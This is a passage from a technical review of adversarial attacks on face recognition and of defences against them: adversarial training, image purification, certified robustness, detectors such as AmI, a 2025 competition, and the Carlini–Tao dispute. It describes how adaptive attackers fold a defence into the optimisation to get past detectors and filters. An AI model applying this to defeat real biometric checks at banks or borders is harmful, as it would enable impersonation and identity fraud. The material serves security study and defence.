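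The table shows Yang and colleagues' results on the LFW photographs. The last two columns give the median change, in brightness levels per pixel value, that an attacker with full access needed for dodging. The middle rows show three ways of altering the image before it reaches the network.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Largest change, iterated attack | Typical change, Carlini and Wagner |
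|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 networks) | 98.2–99.7% | 1.1–1.8 | 0.5–0.9 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial training (6 networks) | 85.0–91.3% | 9.8–10.6 | 1.4–2.4 |

Adversarial training gave by far the most protection against the iterated attack, but the networks made errors on 9% to 15% of ordinary pairs, which would be unacceptable at a bank or a border gate. The gain was also much smaller against Carlini and Wagner's method, which minimises the overall change. The training had limited the largest change to any one value, and resistance to that kind of change carried over only partly. Training also took roughly ten times as long, because it required nine attack steps for every photograph.

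Shapira and colleagues report a much smaller loss of accuracy. They trained networks to resist visible but plausible edits, such as making a face slightly older or turning it a little. Their attack, BoundStyle, finds the list of numbers from which a face generator can rebuild the photograph, then changes those numbers in small steps, as PGD changes pixels. It takes about 8 seconds per image, while DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that uses a diffusion model, takes 79. For training, they cut BoundStyle from 30 steps to 3 and added some ordinary pixel noise. They started with networks that already worked well and included unaltered photographs in the training data.

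The accuracy of these networks on unaltered pairs changed by less than one percentage point. But the test had only 216 genuine pairs from LFW and 156 from a second collection, VGG-Face, so each change amounts to a single pair. The threshold also allowed an FMR of 1 in 100. NIST's limit for online services is 1 in 10,000, and the networks might lose accuracy at that stricter threshold.

The training gave modest protection. When the attacker had full access to the defended network, 84.3% of genuine LFW pairs still matched after a medium-strength version of BoundStyle, compared with 70.8% without the training. At full strength, the figures were 50.7% with the training and 39.5% without it, and on VGG-Face they were almost equal (35.3% and 34.6%). People also found it much harder to verify identities after the strongest edits, so some of those failures may be reasonable. Each training run took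 about four days on eight graphics processors, and the researchers needed several runs to find good settings.

Recent work on place recognition, which matches street photographs by comparing templates, also suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) introduces ARAFT, which let one network find the right place for 47.3% of attacked images while lowering its accuracy on ordinary images by 4.6 percentage points. Plain adversarial training did better on attacked images but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 14.3 points. Nobody has shown that ARAFT would work for faces.

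Kilany and Mahfouz warn that a network trained on one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to others. Shapira and colleagues tested a defence called DOA, which trains networks on patches to resist attacks such as patterned glasses. DOA made the networks up to six percentage points worse against BoundStyle.

### Cleaning the image

A system can also try to remove an adversarial pattern before the network receives the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and using fewer brightness levels rounds small changes away. These steps take little computation and need no new training. They barely reduced accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests, but JPEG compression and rounding gave no clear protection against Carlini and Wagner's attack method.

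Diffusion purification is a stronger kind of cleaning. It adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes a version called DiffPure as the standard one for images. If x is the image and z is random noise, the noisy image is

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where a smaller value of a means more noise. With a = 0.9 and pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 brightness levels. An adversarial pattern of 8 levels disappears in it, and the diffusion model has little reason to restore the pattern because it learned from ordinary pictures.

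A crease beside the mouth or the exact edge of an eyelid may be as faint as an adversarial perturbation, and the diffusion model replaces such details with ones typical of the faces in its training data. A classifier can usually still recognise a dog when the texture of its fur changes, but a face recognition network has to tell apart people who may differ mainly in small details, so cleaning can lower a genuine user's similarity score. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that purify only the images a detector has flagged, to avoid rejecting too many genuine users, though those flagged by mistake may still be rejected.

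Shapira and colleagues found that cleaning images with DiffPure raised the share of pairs of photographs of the same person that matched by up to 36.6 percentage points against DiffPrivate, but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. Simpler filters raised the share by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate and by at most 6 against BoundStyle. The researchers conclude that DiffPrivate relies partly on hidden pixel noise, which cleaning removes. BoundStyle changes broad features such as apparent age and lighting, so there is little noise to remove. Even where cleaning works, an attacker can prepare for it. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) presents a way to alter photographs that makes purification less effective.

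### Proofs that small changes cannot succeed

All these results come from particular attacks, and a better one might succeed. A certificate instead proves that no change below a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the decision on a given input. Certified accuracy at a chosen size is the share of test inputs that the model gets right with a certified radius of at least that size. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), this is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size.

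The most widely used method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes a vote on the category. A small change to the image barely changes the range of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the best possible guarantee of this kind in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The winning category stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 norm is below

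R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With shares of 90% and 10%, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 1.28σ.

A face matcher has no categories to vote on, but it can average the similarity between the noisy copies and the enrolled template. If this average is m and the threshold is τ, the same mathematics guarantees that the average stays on the same side of the threshold for every change smaller than

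R = σ · |Φ⁻¹((1 + m)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + τ)/2)|.

Noise with σ at 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, makes a picture very grainy. With that noise and the earlier threshold of 0.34, the radius R is 0.079 for a stranger with an average similarity of 0.10. Spread evenly over the 37,632 values of a typical face image, that is a change of 0.1 levels per value. For a genuine user with an average similarity of 0.70, the change is 0.2 levels. Carlini and Wagner's method typically needed between 0.4 and 0.9 levels to fool the undefended networks in Yang and colleagues' tests, so these guarantees would not cover such attacks. More noise would increase the radius but hide more of the face.

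Tests on real systems also give very small radii. In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2025), Korzh, Karimov and colleagues smoothed the templates of two speaker recognition models with 1,118 enrolled people. At their usual noise level, the largest radii they plot are about 0.005. Spread over a three-second clip, this allows each value to change by about 0.002% of the maximum amplitude, less than 1/400 of the 1% limit in the playback attacks described earlier. Each calculation used up to 100,000 noisy copies and took 30 seconds for one model and 120 for the other. Smoothing also raised the equal error rate of the more accurate model from 0.34% to 0.89%.

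The certificate can also be wrong. The system can only estimate the average, so each step of the calculation has a small chance of error, which Korzh and colleagues set at 0.1%. The calculation needs one step for each enrolled person and one more for the radius. By their formula, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 1 − 0.999¹¹¹⁹, or 67%. Setting the chance at one in a million per step would reduce this to about 0.1%, and they found that stricter settings had little effect on the radii.

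Their method finds the two closest enrolled speakers, so it applies to identification but not directly to verification. It also needs a separate calculation to certify each recording, even when the recordings are of the same person. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied smoothing to edits that preserve a person's identity and found that certified accuracy was "remarkably low".

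Another approach avoids random noise by limiting how quickly the network's output can change. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for networks whose output, before scaling to length one, never changes by more than the input does. If that output has length ℓ, an input change of size r can turn it by at most arcsin(r/ℓ). Suppose a genuine user's template is 45 degrees from the enrolled one and the system accepts up to 70 degrees. No change smaller than ℓ · sin 25°, or about 0.42ℓ, can then make the system reject the user. This guarantee suits verification and takes a single pass through the network, but it covers only small changes if the output is short.

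The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that someone who controls a network's weights can exploit this rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Certificates also cover only images within their radius, and the generated faces described earlier need not resemble any existing photograph. Kim and colleagues tested these faces on adversarially trained networks and on Paik's certified network, and concluded that even the certified network was potentially vulnerable.

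### Detecting altered images

A system can try to detect altered images and reject them, instead of making the matcher resist them. The most direct way is to train a second network to tell clean photographs from altered ones. This network can learn to spot very faint patterns, but only if they resemble those in its training data.

Feature squeezing needs no examples of attacks. The system simplifies a copy of the image, for example by blurring it or rounding its brightness values, and compares the templates of the two versions. If q(x) is the simplified copy, the score is

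D = 1 − f(x) · f(q(x)).

A genuine photograph might have a similarity of 0.98 to its simplified copy, giving a score of 0.02. If simplifying an adversarial image destroys the pattern, the similarity might fall to 0.60, raising the score to 0.40. The method is unlikely to detect attacks like BoundStyle, whose effect mostly survives such filters.

Statistical detectors look at the values that the recognition network computes on the way to a template. The developer records the mean mⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of each internal value hⱼ over many genuine photographs. For a new image, the system calculates

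d² = Σ ((hⱼ − mⱼ)/σⱼ)²

and flags the image if the total is unusually high. With 100 values, a genuine photograph scores about 100 on average, while an image whose values are all 1.5 standard deviations from the mean scores 225. More elaborate versions also consider which values usually rise together. None of this requires anyone to know what a value represents, unlike AmI, a detector that looks for neurons tied to facial features.

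As with liveness checks, false alarms can outnumber the attacks caught. Suppose 100 of a million attempts are attacks, and the detector catches 94% of attacks but wrongly flags 10% of genuine attempts. It catches 94 attacks and raises 99,990 false alarms, or about 1,064 for each attack caught. Catching the other six attacks would barely change that ratio. The detector would have to flag only one in about 10,600 genuine attempts to get down to one false alarm per attack caught.

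An operator could respond to an alarm by asking for another photograph or a code, which would make false alarms less disruptive. Shapira and colleagues point out that people also edit their pictures for harmless reasons, such as applying beauty filters. A detector that correctly flags these edits would still inconvenience honest users, and it would not establish whose face the picture shows.

### The 2025 detection and resilience challenge

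Few studies compare defences from different teams on the same images. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that did so at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). Entries in the detection track had to tell clean images from altered ones, and those in the resilience track had to match faces correctly despite the alterations.

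The organisers supplied photographs from LFW and from CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity pictures, and versions of them altered by ten attack methods. Four were variants of the iterated fast gradient sign method (IFGSM, MIFGSM, DI2FGSM and TI-FGSM). Carlini and Wagner's method, L-BFGS and DeepFool search for the smallest successful change. JSMA alters the most influential pixels, PI-FGSM concentrates its noise in patches, and the tenth is an evolutionary search that needs no gradients.

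The final test used a private set of good-quality pictures like those in visa applications, with 11,000 pairs of pictures of the same person and 100,000 pairs of different people. The organisers made 44,000 dodging attacks with four methods and 220,000 impersonation attacks with two of them. Of the four methods, only PI-FGSM had appeared in the training data. The others were SI-FGSM, which also uses gradients, and two crude alterations that do not: a grid of black lines over the face, and a change to the most significant bit of the pixel values, which leaves visible marks.

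The table shows the detection results. The organisers scored each entry by adding up its ranks on four measures of accuracy, so a lower score is better. The last column applies the earlier assumption of one attack in 10,000 attempts.

| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged | Combined score | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 7 | about 350 |
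| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 12 | about 1,700 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 12 | about 47 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 13 | about 1,500 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 16 | none caught |

The winner, BioLab-0, was a small network designed to pick up fine traces. Its developers trained it to identify which of the ten attacks had produced an image, then added up its scores for all ten to decide whether the image was altered. Team-Roma gave its network several versions of each picture, including compressed and greyscale ones. This network's low false alarm rate would make it the most practical of the five where attacks are rare, even though it missed more of them. Most of its misses probably came from the black grid attack, which it was much worse at separating from clean images than the other attacks.

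In the resilience track, the score was (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate). Team-Roma won with 0.5123, using FaceNet and a slight blur. A team called Gradient Ascent used a network to restore the image before matching it, and its two entries scored 0.4239 and 0.4193. SaeidUCC's adversarially trained network came last with 0.2393. This result is weak evidence against adversarial training, because the network's equal error rate was 39% even on unaltered pictures, compared with 4% for Team-Roma.

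Blurring worked well against SI-FGSM, which succeeded in 14% of dodging attempts and 6% of impersonation attempts against Team-Roma. PI-FGSM succeeded in 41% and 20% of attempts. The two crude alterations prevented a match in 71% and 82% of cases, but a person or a simple quality check would notice them. The organisers did not test FaceNet without the blur, so some of the resistance may come from FaceNet itself. They made the gradient attacks on ArcFace, so those attacks had to transfer to FaceNet, and the diffusion attacks described earlier also transferred less well to FaceNet than to other networks.

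### Attackers who know the defence

The competition did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the defences. The organisers used an ArcFace network that was not among the entries to generate the gradient attacks, and did not use the submitted detectors or filters to make the attacks more effective. Tremoço and colleagues chose this black-box setting because outsiders rarely have access to a commercial system. The results are therefore evidence about attackers who don't know which defence they face, or who reuse an existing tool.

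An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the optimisation. To evade a detector, such as a spoof detector, the attacker adds its score as a penalty. To defeat blurring, they blur the image at every step and keep only patterns that survive. If the defence is random, they average over many random versions, as the designers of patterned glasses average over camera angles. Rounding and compression can produce gradients of zero, which makes ordinary gradient attacks fail, but the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradients. A defence that only hides the gradients can therefore do very well in a standard test without making the matcher any harder to fool.

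Shapira and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence. They applied the strongest version of DiffPrivate to genuine LFW pairs and tested them on a network called RepVGG. Without a defence, 38.0% of the pairs still matched. With their adversarial training, 88.9% matched when the attacker designed the images on the undefended network, but only 50.0% matched when the attacker used the defended one. The improvement over no defence therefore fell from 51 percentage points to 12. With feature squeezing as a filter, 69.9% matched when the attacker did not account for it. They did not test the filters against an attacker who knew about them, so that figure may also be too optimistic.

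Adaptive attacks are the proper test because a deployed defence stays the same while attackers can study it and try again. But these attacks can be hard to carry out well, so a failed attack may only mean that the tester did it badly. One check is to let the attacker make larger and larger changes to the input. If the success rate does not eventually approach 100%, the attack is probably flawed.

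An operator who keeps the defence secret may do better than an adaptive test suggests, since the attacker has to guess what the defence is. For the RepVGG network, the result would probably be between 50.0% and 88.9%. But relying on the higher figure means relying on secrecy, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

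## Detecting attacks through neurons tied to facial features

The statistical detectors in the previous section flag unusual values inside a network without identifying what those values represent. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) tried to build a detector that uses what the values represent. They hypothesised that a genuine match depends on features people can name, such as eye colour or nose shape, and that an attacked match does not.

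Tao and colleagues give the example of a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher, faintly altered with Carlini and Wagner's method. VGG-Face, a network that chooses among the people in its training data, identified her as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth looked the same as before, so the researchers reasoned that the wrong answer could not depend on them. If so, making the network rely more on such features should change its answer for attacked photographs but not for unaltered ones. Their detector, AmI, makes this change in a copy of the network and checks whether the copy gives the same answer as the original.

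### Finding the neurons for a nose

AmI first finds the neurons that respond to each facial feature. To find the neurons for the nose, it pastes other people's noses onto a photograph of one person's face. It runs all the pictures through the network and records how much each neuron's output changes. A neuron passes this test if its change is larger than the median for its layer.

The other test keeps the nose and changes the rest, by pasting the first person's nose onto other people's faces. A neuron passes if its change is no larger than the median. AmI then takes the neurons that pass both tests, which Tao and colleagues call witnesses:

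witnesses = {neurons that change when the nose changes} ∩ {neurons that stay steady when the nose stays}.

Suppose a layer has four neurons whose outputs change by 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 when the nose changes, and by 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9 when everything except the nose changes. The medians are 0.5 and 0.4. Neuron 1 passes both tests because its change is above the first median and below the second. Neuron 2 passes only the first test because it reacts to the nose but also to everything else. Neuron 3 passes only the second because it hardly reacts to either change. Neuron 4 fails both.

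Tao and colleagues repeated this with ten photographs, took a majority vote, and did the same for the left eye, the right eye and the mouth. Software outlined the features and people labelled them. Every layer had fewer than 20 witnesses for each feature, although the layers contain between 64 and 4,096 neurons. But the tests use medians, so about half of a layer's neurons pass each one even if none responds specifically to noses.

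To check the witnesses, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from the witnesses' values whether a picture contained the feature. It was right 94% to 99% of the time on photographs from the VGG-Face collection, compared with 83% to 96% for a classifier that used the network's face template. This is good evidence that the witnesses carry information about noses and eyes, but weaker evidence that they distinguish one person's nose from another's. The researchers themselves swapped noses instead of blanking them out because the mere presence of a nose should not help identify anyone.

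### Strengthening some neurons and weakening the rest

AmI then makes an altered copy of the network, without any further training. Let v be a neuron's value, and let μ, σ and min be the mean, standard deviation and lowest value of the witnesses in its layer. If a neuron is not a witness and its value is above μ, AmI reduces it to

v′ = e^(−(v − μ)/(ασ)) · v.

It increases the value of every witness to

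v′ = εv + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))) · v.

Tao and colleagues used 100 ordinary photographs to choose the settings α = 100, β = 60 and ε = 1.15. These values change each neuron only slightly. A non-witness neuron two standard deviations above μ loses 2% of its value, while a witness two standard deviations above the minimum gains 18%. A smaller β strengthens witnesses more, so the same witness would gain 37% with β at 8 and 48% with β at 5. The changes build up because AmI applies them in successive layers.

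As part of the weakening, AmI also trims the edges of non-witness neurons' maps in the pooling layers, where the network condenses its internal maps of the image. It then stretches what remains back to the original size. In one layer, for example, it cuts a map of 28 by 28 values to 24 by 24 and enlarges it again.

Each new photograph goes through both networks. If they name different people, AmI flags it as an attack.

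### The reported results

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven attacks, with 100 images for each. The attacks were a patch, a pair of patterned glasses, three versions of Carlini and Wagner's method, FGSM, and iterated FGSM. They ran the first five with two choices of target, which gave twelve tests. They compared AmI with feature squeezing, the detector described earlier that simplifies the image and checks whether the model's output changes. The table also shows their results with parts of AmI removed.

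| Detector | Attacks caught, average of twelve tests | Genuine photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AmI | 94% | 9.91% |
| Feature squeezing | 55% | 23.32% |
| AmI, neurons chosen only by changing the feature | 95% | 20.41% |
| AmI, neurons chosen only by keeping the feature | 90% | 30.61% |
| AmI, weakening only | 89% | 7.87% |
| AmI, strengthening only | 58% | 2.33% |
| AmI, without the witnesses for one feature | 90–93% | 18–27% |

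AmI caught between 85% and 100% of the attack images in each test, and did worst on the glasses. It wrongly flagged 8.97% of 1,000 photographs from another collection, CelebA, while feature squeezing flagged 28.43%. As in the earlier example, a false alarm rate near 10% is still too high where attacks are rare.

The results for the reduced versions support using both tests to choose neurons, since using either test alone at least doubled the false alarms. They explain less about why AmI catches attacks. Leaving out the nose barely affected detection but nearly tripled the false alarms. Strengthening alone caught only 8% to 19% of attacks using patches and glasses, so most of the detection of these attacks came from weakening. Because weakening includes trimming and stretching the maps, some of the success may be unrelated to facial features. Random resizing of the whole image also gave some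 protection in Yang and colleagues' tests.

The high detection rates may have another explanation. Carlini and Wagner's method looks for the smallest change that works, so its images often lie just over the boundary between two people, and almost any disturbance of the network could push them back across it. Tao and colleagues could have tested this by strengthening the same number of randomly chosen neurons, but they report no such comparison.

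### Carlini's attack

Tao and colleagues presented AmI at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as a spotlight, an honour given to about 3% of submissions. A few months later, Nicholas Carlini of Google, who had helped invent one of the attacks used in the tests, published a short reply, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019). Its abstract is the single word "No", meaning that AmI is not robust to such examples.

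Carlini chose a wrong name at random and altered the photograph, without taking AmI into account, until the original network gave that name with high confidence. He then checked whether AmI's altered network gave the same wrong name, and started again if it did not. The attack eventually succeeded on every photograph, with a median of 25 attempts. No pixel value changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half brightness levels.

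Carlini calls this attack oblivious to the defence. He made each image without using the defence, but he did use it to choose which image to keep. He expected an adaptive attack to be much more efficient but did not try one, partly because Tao and colleagues had written AmI in Caffe, a software framework he did not want to use.

### The missing threat model

Carlini also complained that the AmI paper has no threat model, which would state what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants and how much the attacker may change the input. He learned of the 0.01 limit only when the researchers told him privately, and he noted that it is about a third of the limit in most earlier work. Without a published limit, a critic can always choose an attack large enough to succeed, and a defender can dismiss any successful attack as too large.

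A limit of 0.01 also does not fit some of the attacks in AmI's own tests. The patch, the glasses and one of the three versions of Carlini and Wagner's method would exceed it because they make large changes to a limited number of pixels.

None of the three reviews published on NeurIPS's page for *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) asked for a test against an attacker who knew about the detector. The reviewers asked whether AmI would work on other tasks, how to choose the features and why the researchers used words such as "causality". One reviewer asked why strengthening alone failed against patches and glasses, and another wrote that they were not an expert on adversarial methods.

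Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, criticize Carlini's test in turn. They point out that he evaluated AmI on images that both networks misnamed in the same way, which are by definition the ones AmI misses, and that he did not publish how many images he had made in total. This is a fair criticism of his claim that AmI detects 0% of attacks, because any detector that ever misses an attack would score 0% on images selected for getting past it. But a real attacker would select images in the same way. The median of 25 attempts is more informative because it shows how much extra work AmI creates for an attacker.

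### Attempts to repeat the results

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) reported that AmI depends heavily on its settings and can still detect Carlini's attack with different ones. Ma withdrew the paper nine days after posting it, but the 2025 paper makes the same argument in more detail.

Ma and Ye could not reproduce AmI's detection rates using the published code and images with β at its default of 60. AmI caught 19% of the images in one patch test, compared with the reported 97%. It caught 36% and 44% in the two tests with glasses, where Tao and colleagues had reported 85%. With β at 8, the rate in the patch test rose to the reported 97%. By changing β, Ma and Ye matched all six of the published figures they tried, but they needed five different values, from 8 to 19. An operator cannot adjust β for each attack because he does not know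 in advance which attack will be used.

Ma and Ye conclude that the original results came from tuning β. Their experiment shows that tuning can produce those figures, but not that Tao and colleagues obtained them that way. The original tests suggest another explanation, because weakening alone, which does not use β, caught 94% of the same patch images. If AmI caught only 19% in the new test, the weakening step was probably not working as it had in 2018, whatever the value of β.

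Ma and Ye also claim that AmI detects Carlini's images when β is set to 5. They used his code to make 6,705 images and ran them through AmI with both settings. They counted an image as fooling the system if the original network gave the wrong name.

| Result | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Named correctly, not flagged | 4,241 | 437 |
| Named correctly, flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Fooled, flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
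| Fooled, missed | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With β at 5, AmI caught all 1,320 images that fooled the original network, including the three it had missed at the default setting. But it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the network had identified correctly, or about 92%, which would make it unusable in practice. Flagging 92% of images at random would catch all three of the previously missed images 78% of the time, although AmI did better than random flagging on the full set of fooled images.

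These correctly named pictures were failed attacks rather than clean photographs, so 92% is not quite AmI's false alarm rate for ordinary users. Ma and Ye do not report that rate for any of their tuned settings. Because the attacks changed the pictures only slightly, a detector that flags most of them would probably flag many clean photographs too.

The number of images that fooled the original network also differs between the two columns, rising from 13 to 1,320. β cannot explain this rise, because AmI's settings do not affect whether an image fools that network. Ma and Ye report that only 4,264 attacks ran successfully at the default setting, so the left column omits 2,441 images. These could account for the rise only if 1,307 of them, more than half, fooled the network, compared with 0.3% of the images in the left column. That is arithmetically possible, but the two columns would then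 cover very different sets of images. A change in the software or in how it prepared the images could also explain the difference.

Ma and Ye found that the results also varied with the computer. In PyTorch, a newer framework, AmI caught two of three successful attacks on Windows and two of four on a Mac. In Caffe on Linux, it caught none of four. These samples are too small to measure the effect of any one system. In some cases the original network named a person correctly on Windows and wrongly on the Mac, so part of the variation comes from the attack or the recognition network rather than from AmI. Tao and colleagues later added a PyTorch version to their published code, and Ma and Ye note that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy.

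### What 25 attempts imply

Carlini's result is easier to reconcile with the original one than the dispute suggests. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of getting past AmI. A median of 25 attempts then means that

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5,

which gives p = 2.7%. AmI would therefore catch about 97% of single attempts, in line with the 97% to 100% that Tao and colleagues reported for the version of Carlini and Wagner's method that limits the largest change to any pixel. The chance probably varies between photographs, so 2.7% is only a rough figure.

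An attacker with his own copy of the system can test images privately and submit only the one that works. With AmI in place, he needs about 25 times as much computation, but the operator gets no warning. If he has to make every attempt on the live system, his chance of getting through is about 13% in 5 attempts and 24% in 10. It would rise to 75% over the 50 failures that NIST allows, or 94% over the 100 it allows with spoof checks. AmI would be useful mainly if the operator treated the first few alarms as a sign of an attack.

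These figures apply to an attacker who will accept any wrong name. Carlini picked the name at random, and he claims to have defeated AmI only for attacks of this kind. Someone who wants to pass as a particular person would have to keep the same target throughout and might need more attempts.

Keeping the system secret may not help much either. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) made adversarial images on a different network and kept those that also fooled VGG-Face. When set to flag 10% of genuine photographs, AmI caught only 12% of the images made with Carlini and Wagner's method and 8% of those from the researchers' own attack, about as many as flagging pictures at random would have caught. An image that fools two separately trained networks may well fool a slightly altered copy of one of them, so AmI seems poorly suited to detecting attacks that transfer. Because the test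 leaves out images that failed to transfer, it does not show how often such an attacker would succeed overall.

### Whether the hypothesis is false

AmI could have failed because its hypothesis is wrong or because it chose the wrong neurons, and there is good reason to suspect the choice of neurons. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 output neurons of a face network, using 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people. They found that no neuron stood for one trait alone. All 512 helped to tell people apart, and about 72% also varied with the person's sex and 55% with the angle of the head, though only slightly.

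Parde and colleagues found that the traits separated much better along directions in template space, each of which combines many neurons, than along single neurons. If noses and eyes are encoded the same way, strengthening a few neurons would also strengthen many other features. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the final layers of a different network, and most of AmI's witnesses were in earlier layers. One way to look for such directions is with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a template as a few active features.

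When the alteration is too faint to see, the hypothesis is almost certainly true in the sense that no visible change in the person's nose or eyes causes the wrong name. But AmI also requires the network's internal representation of the nose to stay the same. If an attack makes the nose neurons respond as they would to the victim's nose, strengthening those neurons will reinforce the wrong answer.

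In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019) found signs of such a shift in pictures of birds, other animals and objects. They trained a model to predict nameable attributes from a network's internal values. For a clean picture of a painted bunting, the model predicted a red belly and a blue head. After an attack changed the classification to "herring gull", it predicted a white belly and a white head. However, they had trained the model to place each picture near the list of attributes for its species. A picture that ends up near the wrong species will therefore tend to get that species' attributes, even if the attack did nothing specific to the colours of the belly or head.

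Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the alterations themselves. An alteration made on one network looked like noise, but when they averaged the alterations from 270 networks for the same picture, the outline of the object appeared, often as a kind of negative that reduced the contrast of its features. People who saw only the averaged pattern chose the right category out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing.

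They then applied only part of each averaged pattern. The part inside the object's outline cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, while the part outside it left accuracy at 61% to 69%. Much of the effect of attacks on objects therefore comes from weakening features that people can recognise, which contradicts a strict version of the hypothesis. However, averaging emphasises what many networks have in common. An attacker who uses a single network also exploits its peculiarities, which may be as hard to name as Tao and colleagues supposed. Nobody in this exchange has repeated the experiment with faces.

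Some attacks on face recognition deliberately change nameable features. Qiu and colleagues' method adds or removes a trait such as glasses, pale skin or arched eyebrows. *Adv-Attribute* (2022) describes an attack that spreads its changes over several traits, and *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) describes one that first predicts which traits matter most for each picture. Qiu and colleagues' measurements still favour the hypothesis. Editing a trait without adding an optimised pattern made the face match the target in at most 0.31% of cases, even when they counted the best of 17 traits. With such a pattern hidden in the edit, the rate was 100%. The edited trait determined where the pattern went and how natural it looked, but the match depended on details that nobody has named.

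A more direct test would be to record the values of AmI's witness neurons before and after an attack. If they barely changed while the network's output did, that would support the stronger form of the hypothesis, even though the detector built on it failed. If they shifted towards the values for the wrong person, choosing better neurons or directions would not fix the method, because the attack would be acting on the same features that AmI strengthens.

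## Heat maps of what a match rests on

AmI depended on finding the right neurons inside the network, which a saliency map doesn't require. A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a network's output. An operator could use one to check whether a match came from a person's face or from a sticker on their forehead. Researchers developed most saliency methods for image classifiers and have had to adapt them to face recognition.

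### Explaining a pair of faces

A classifier's heat map shows which pixels led to a label such as "cat". A face matcher compares two photographs, so the right map depends on both. If a woman wears sunglasses in one photograph, her eyes can't explain why it matches another, however distinctive they are. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) therefore argues that a method should produce a map for each photograph, showing where the two faces are similar if the system accepts the pair and where they differ if it rejects the pair.

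Their method, CorrRISE, hides parts of one photograph and measures how its similarity to the other changes. It makes 500 copies of the photograph, darkens ten randomly placed squares in each, and compares every copy with the unaltered second photograph. It then correlates each pixel's visibility with the similarity score across the copies. Positive correlations mark similar regions, and negative correlations mark dissimilar ones.

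Suppose four copies score 0.70, 0.66, 0.40 and 0.44, and the left eye is visible only in the first two. The correlation between the eye's visibility and the score is then 0.99. A piece of background visible only in the first and third copies has a correlation of zero.

CorrRISE then repeats the process for the other photograph. It masks only one photograph at a time, because the network might match two different people if the same squares covered both faces. The method uses only similarity scores, so it works on any matcher that returns them, but it requires about 1,000 extra comparisons per pair. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) applies CorrRISE unchanged to identification by treating a search as a series of comparisons.

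With access to the network, one can use gradients instead. The simplest way is to calculate how the similarity score changes with each pixel, but these slopes can fluctuate sharply and give a noisy map. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, compute a separate gradient map for each number in the template, scale the maps to the same overall size, and add them up with weights. For the kth of N numbers in two templates x and y of length one, the weight is

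wₖ = xₖyₖ − τ/N,

where τ is the matcher's threshold. The products xₖyₖ add up to the cosine similarity, so the weights add up to the amount by which the pair passes or misses the threshold. With templates (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) and a threshold of 0.34, the weights are −0.17 and 0.63, which add up to 0.46. Pixels with a positive total form the similarity map, and those with a negative total form the dissimilarity map. The method is known as FGGB.

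### A heat map made from an attack

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, make their maps with an attack called LOTS, which Günther had helped to develop. FAME changes a photograph in 500 small steps, each of which lowers its similarity to the other photograph:

x ← x − η · ∇s(x) / max|∇s(x)|.

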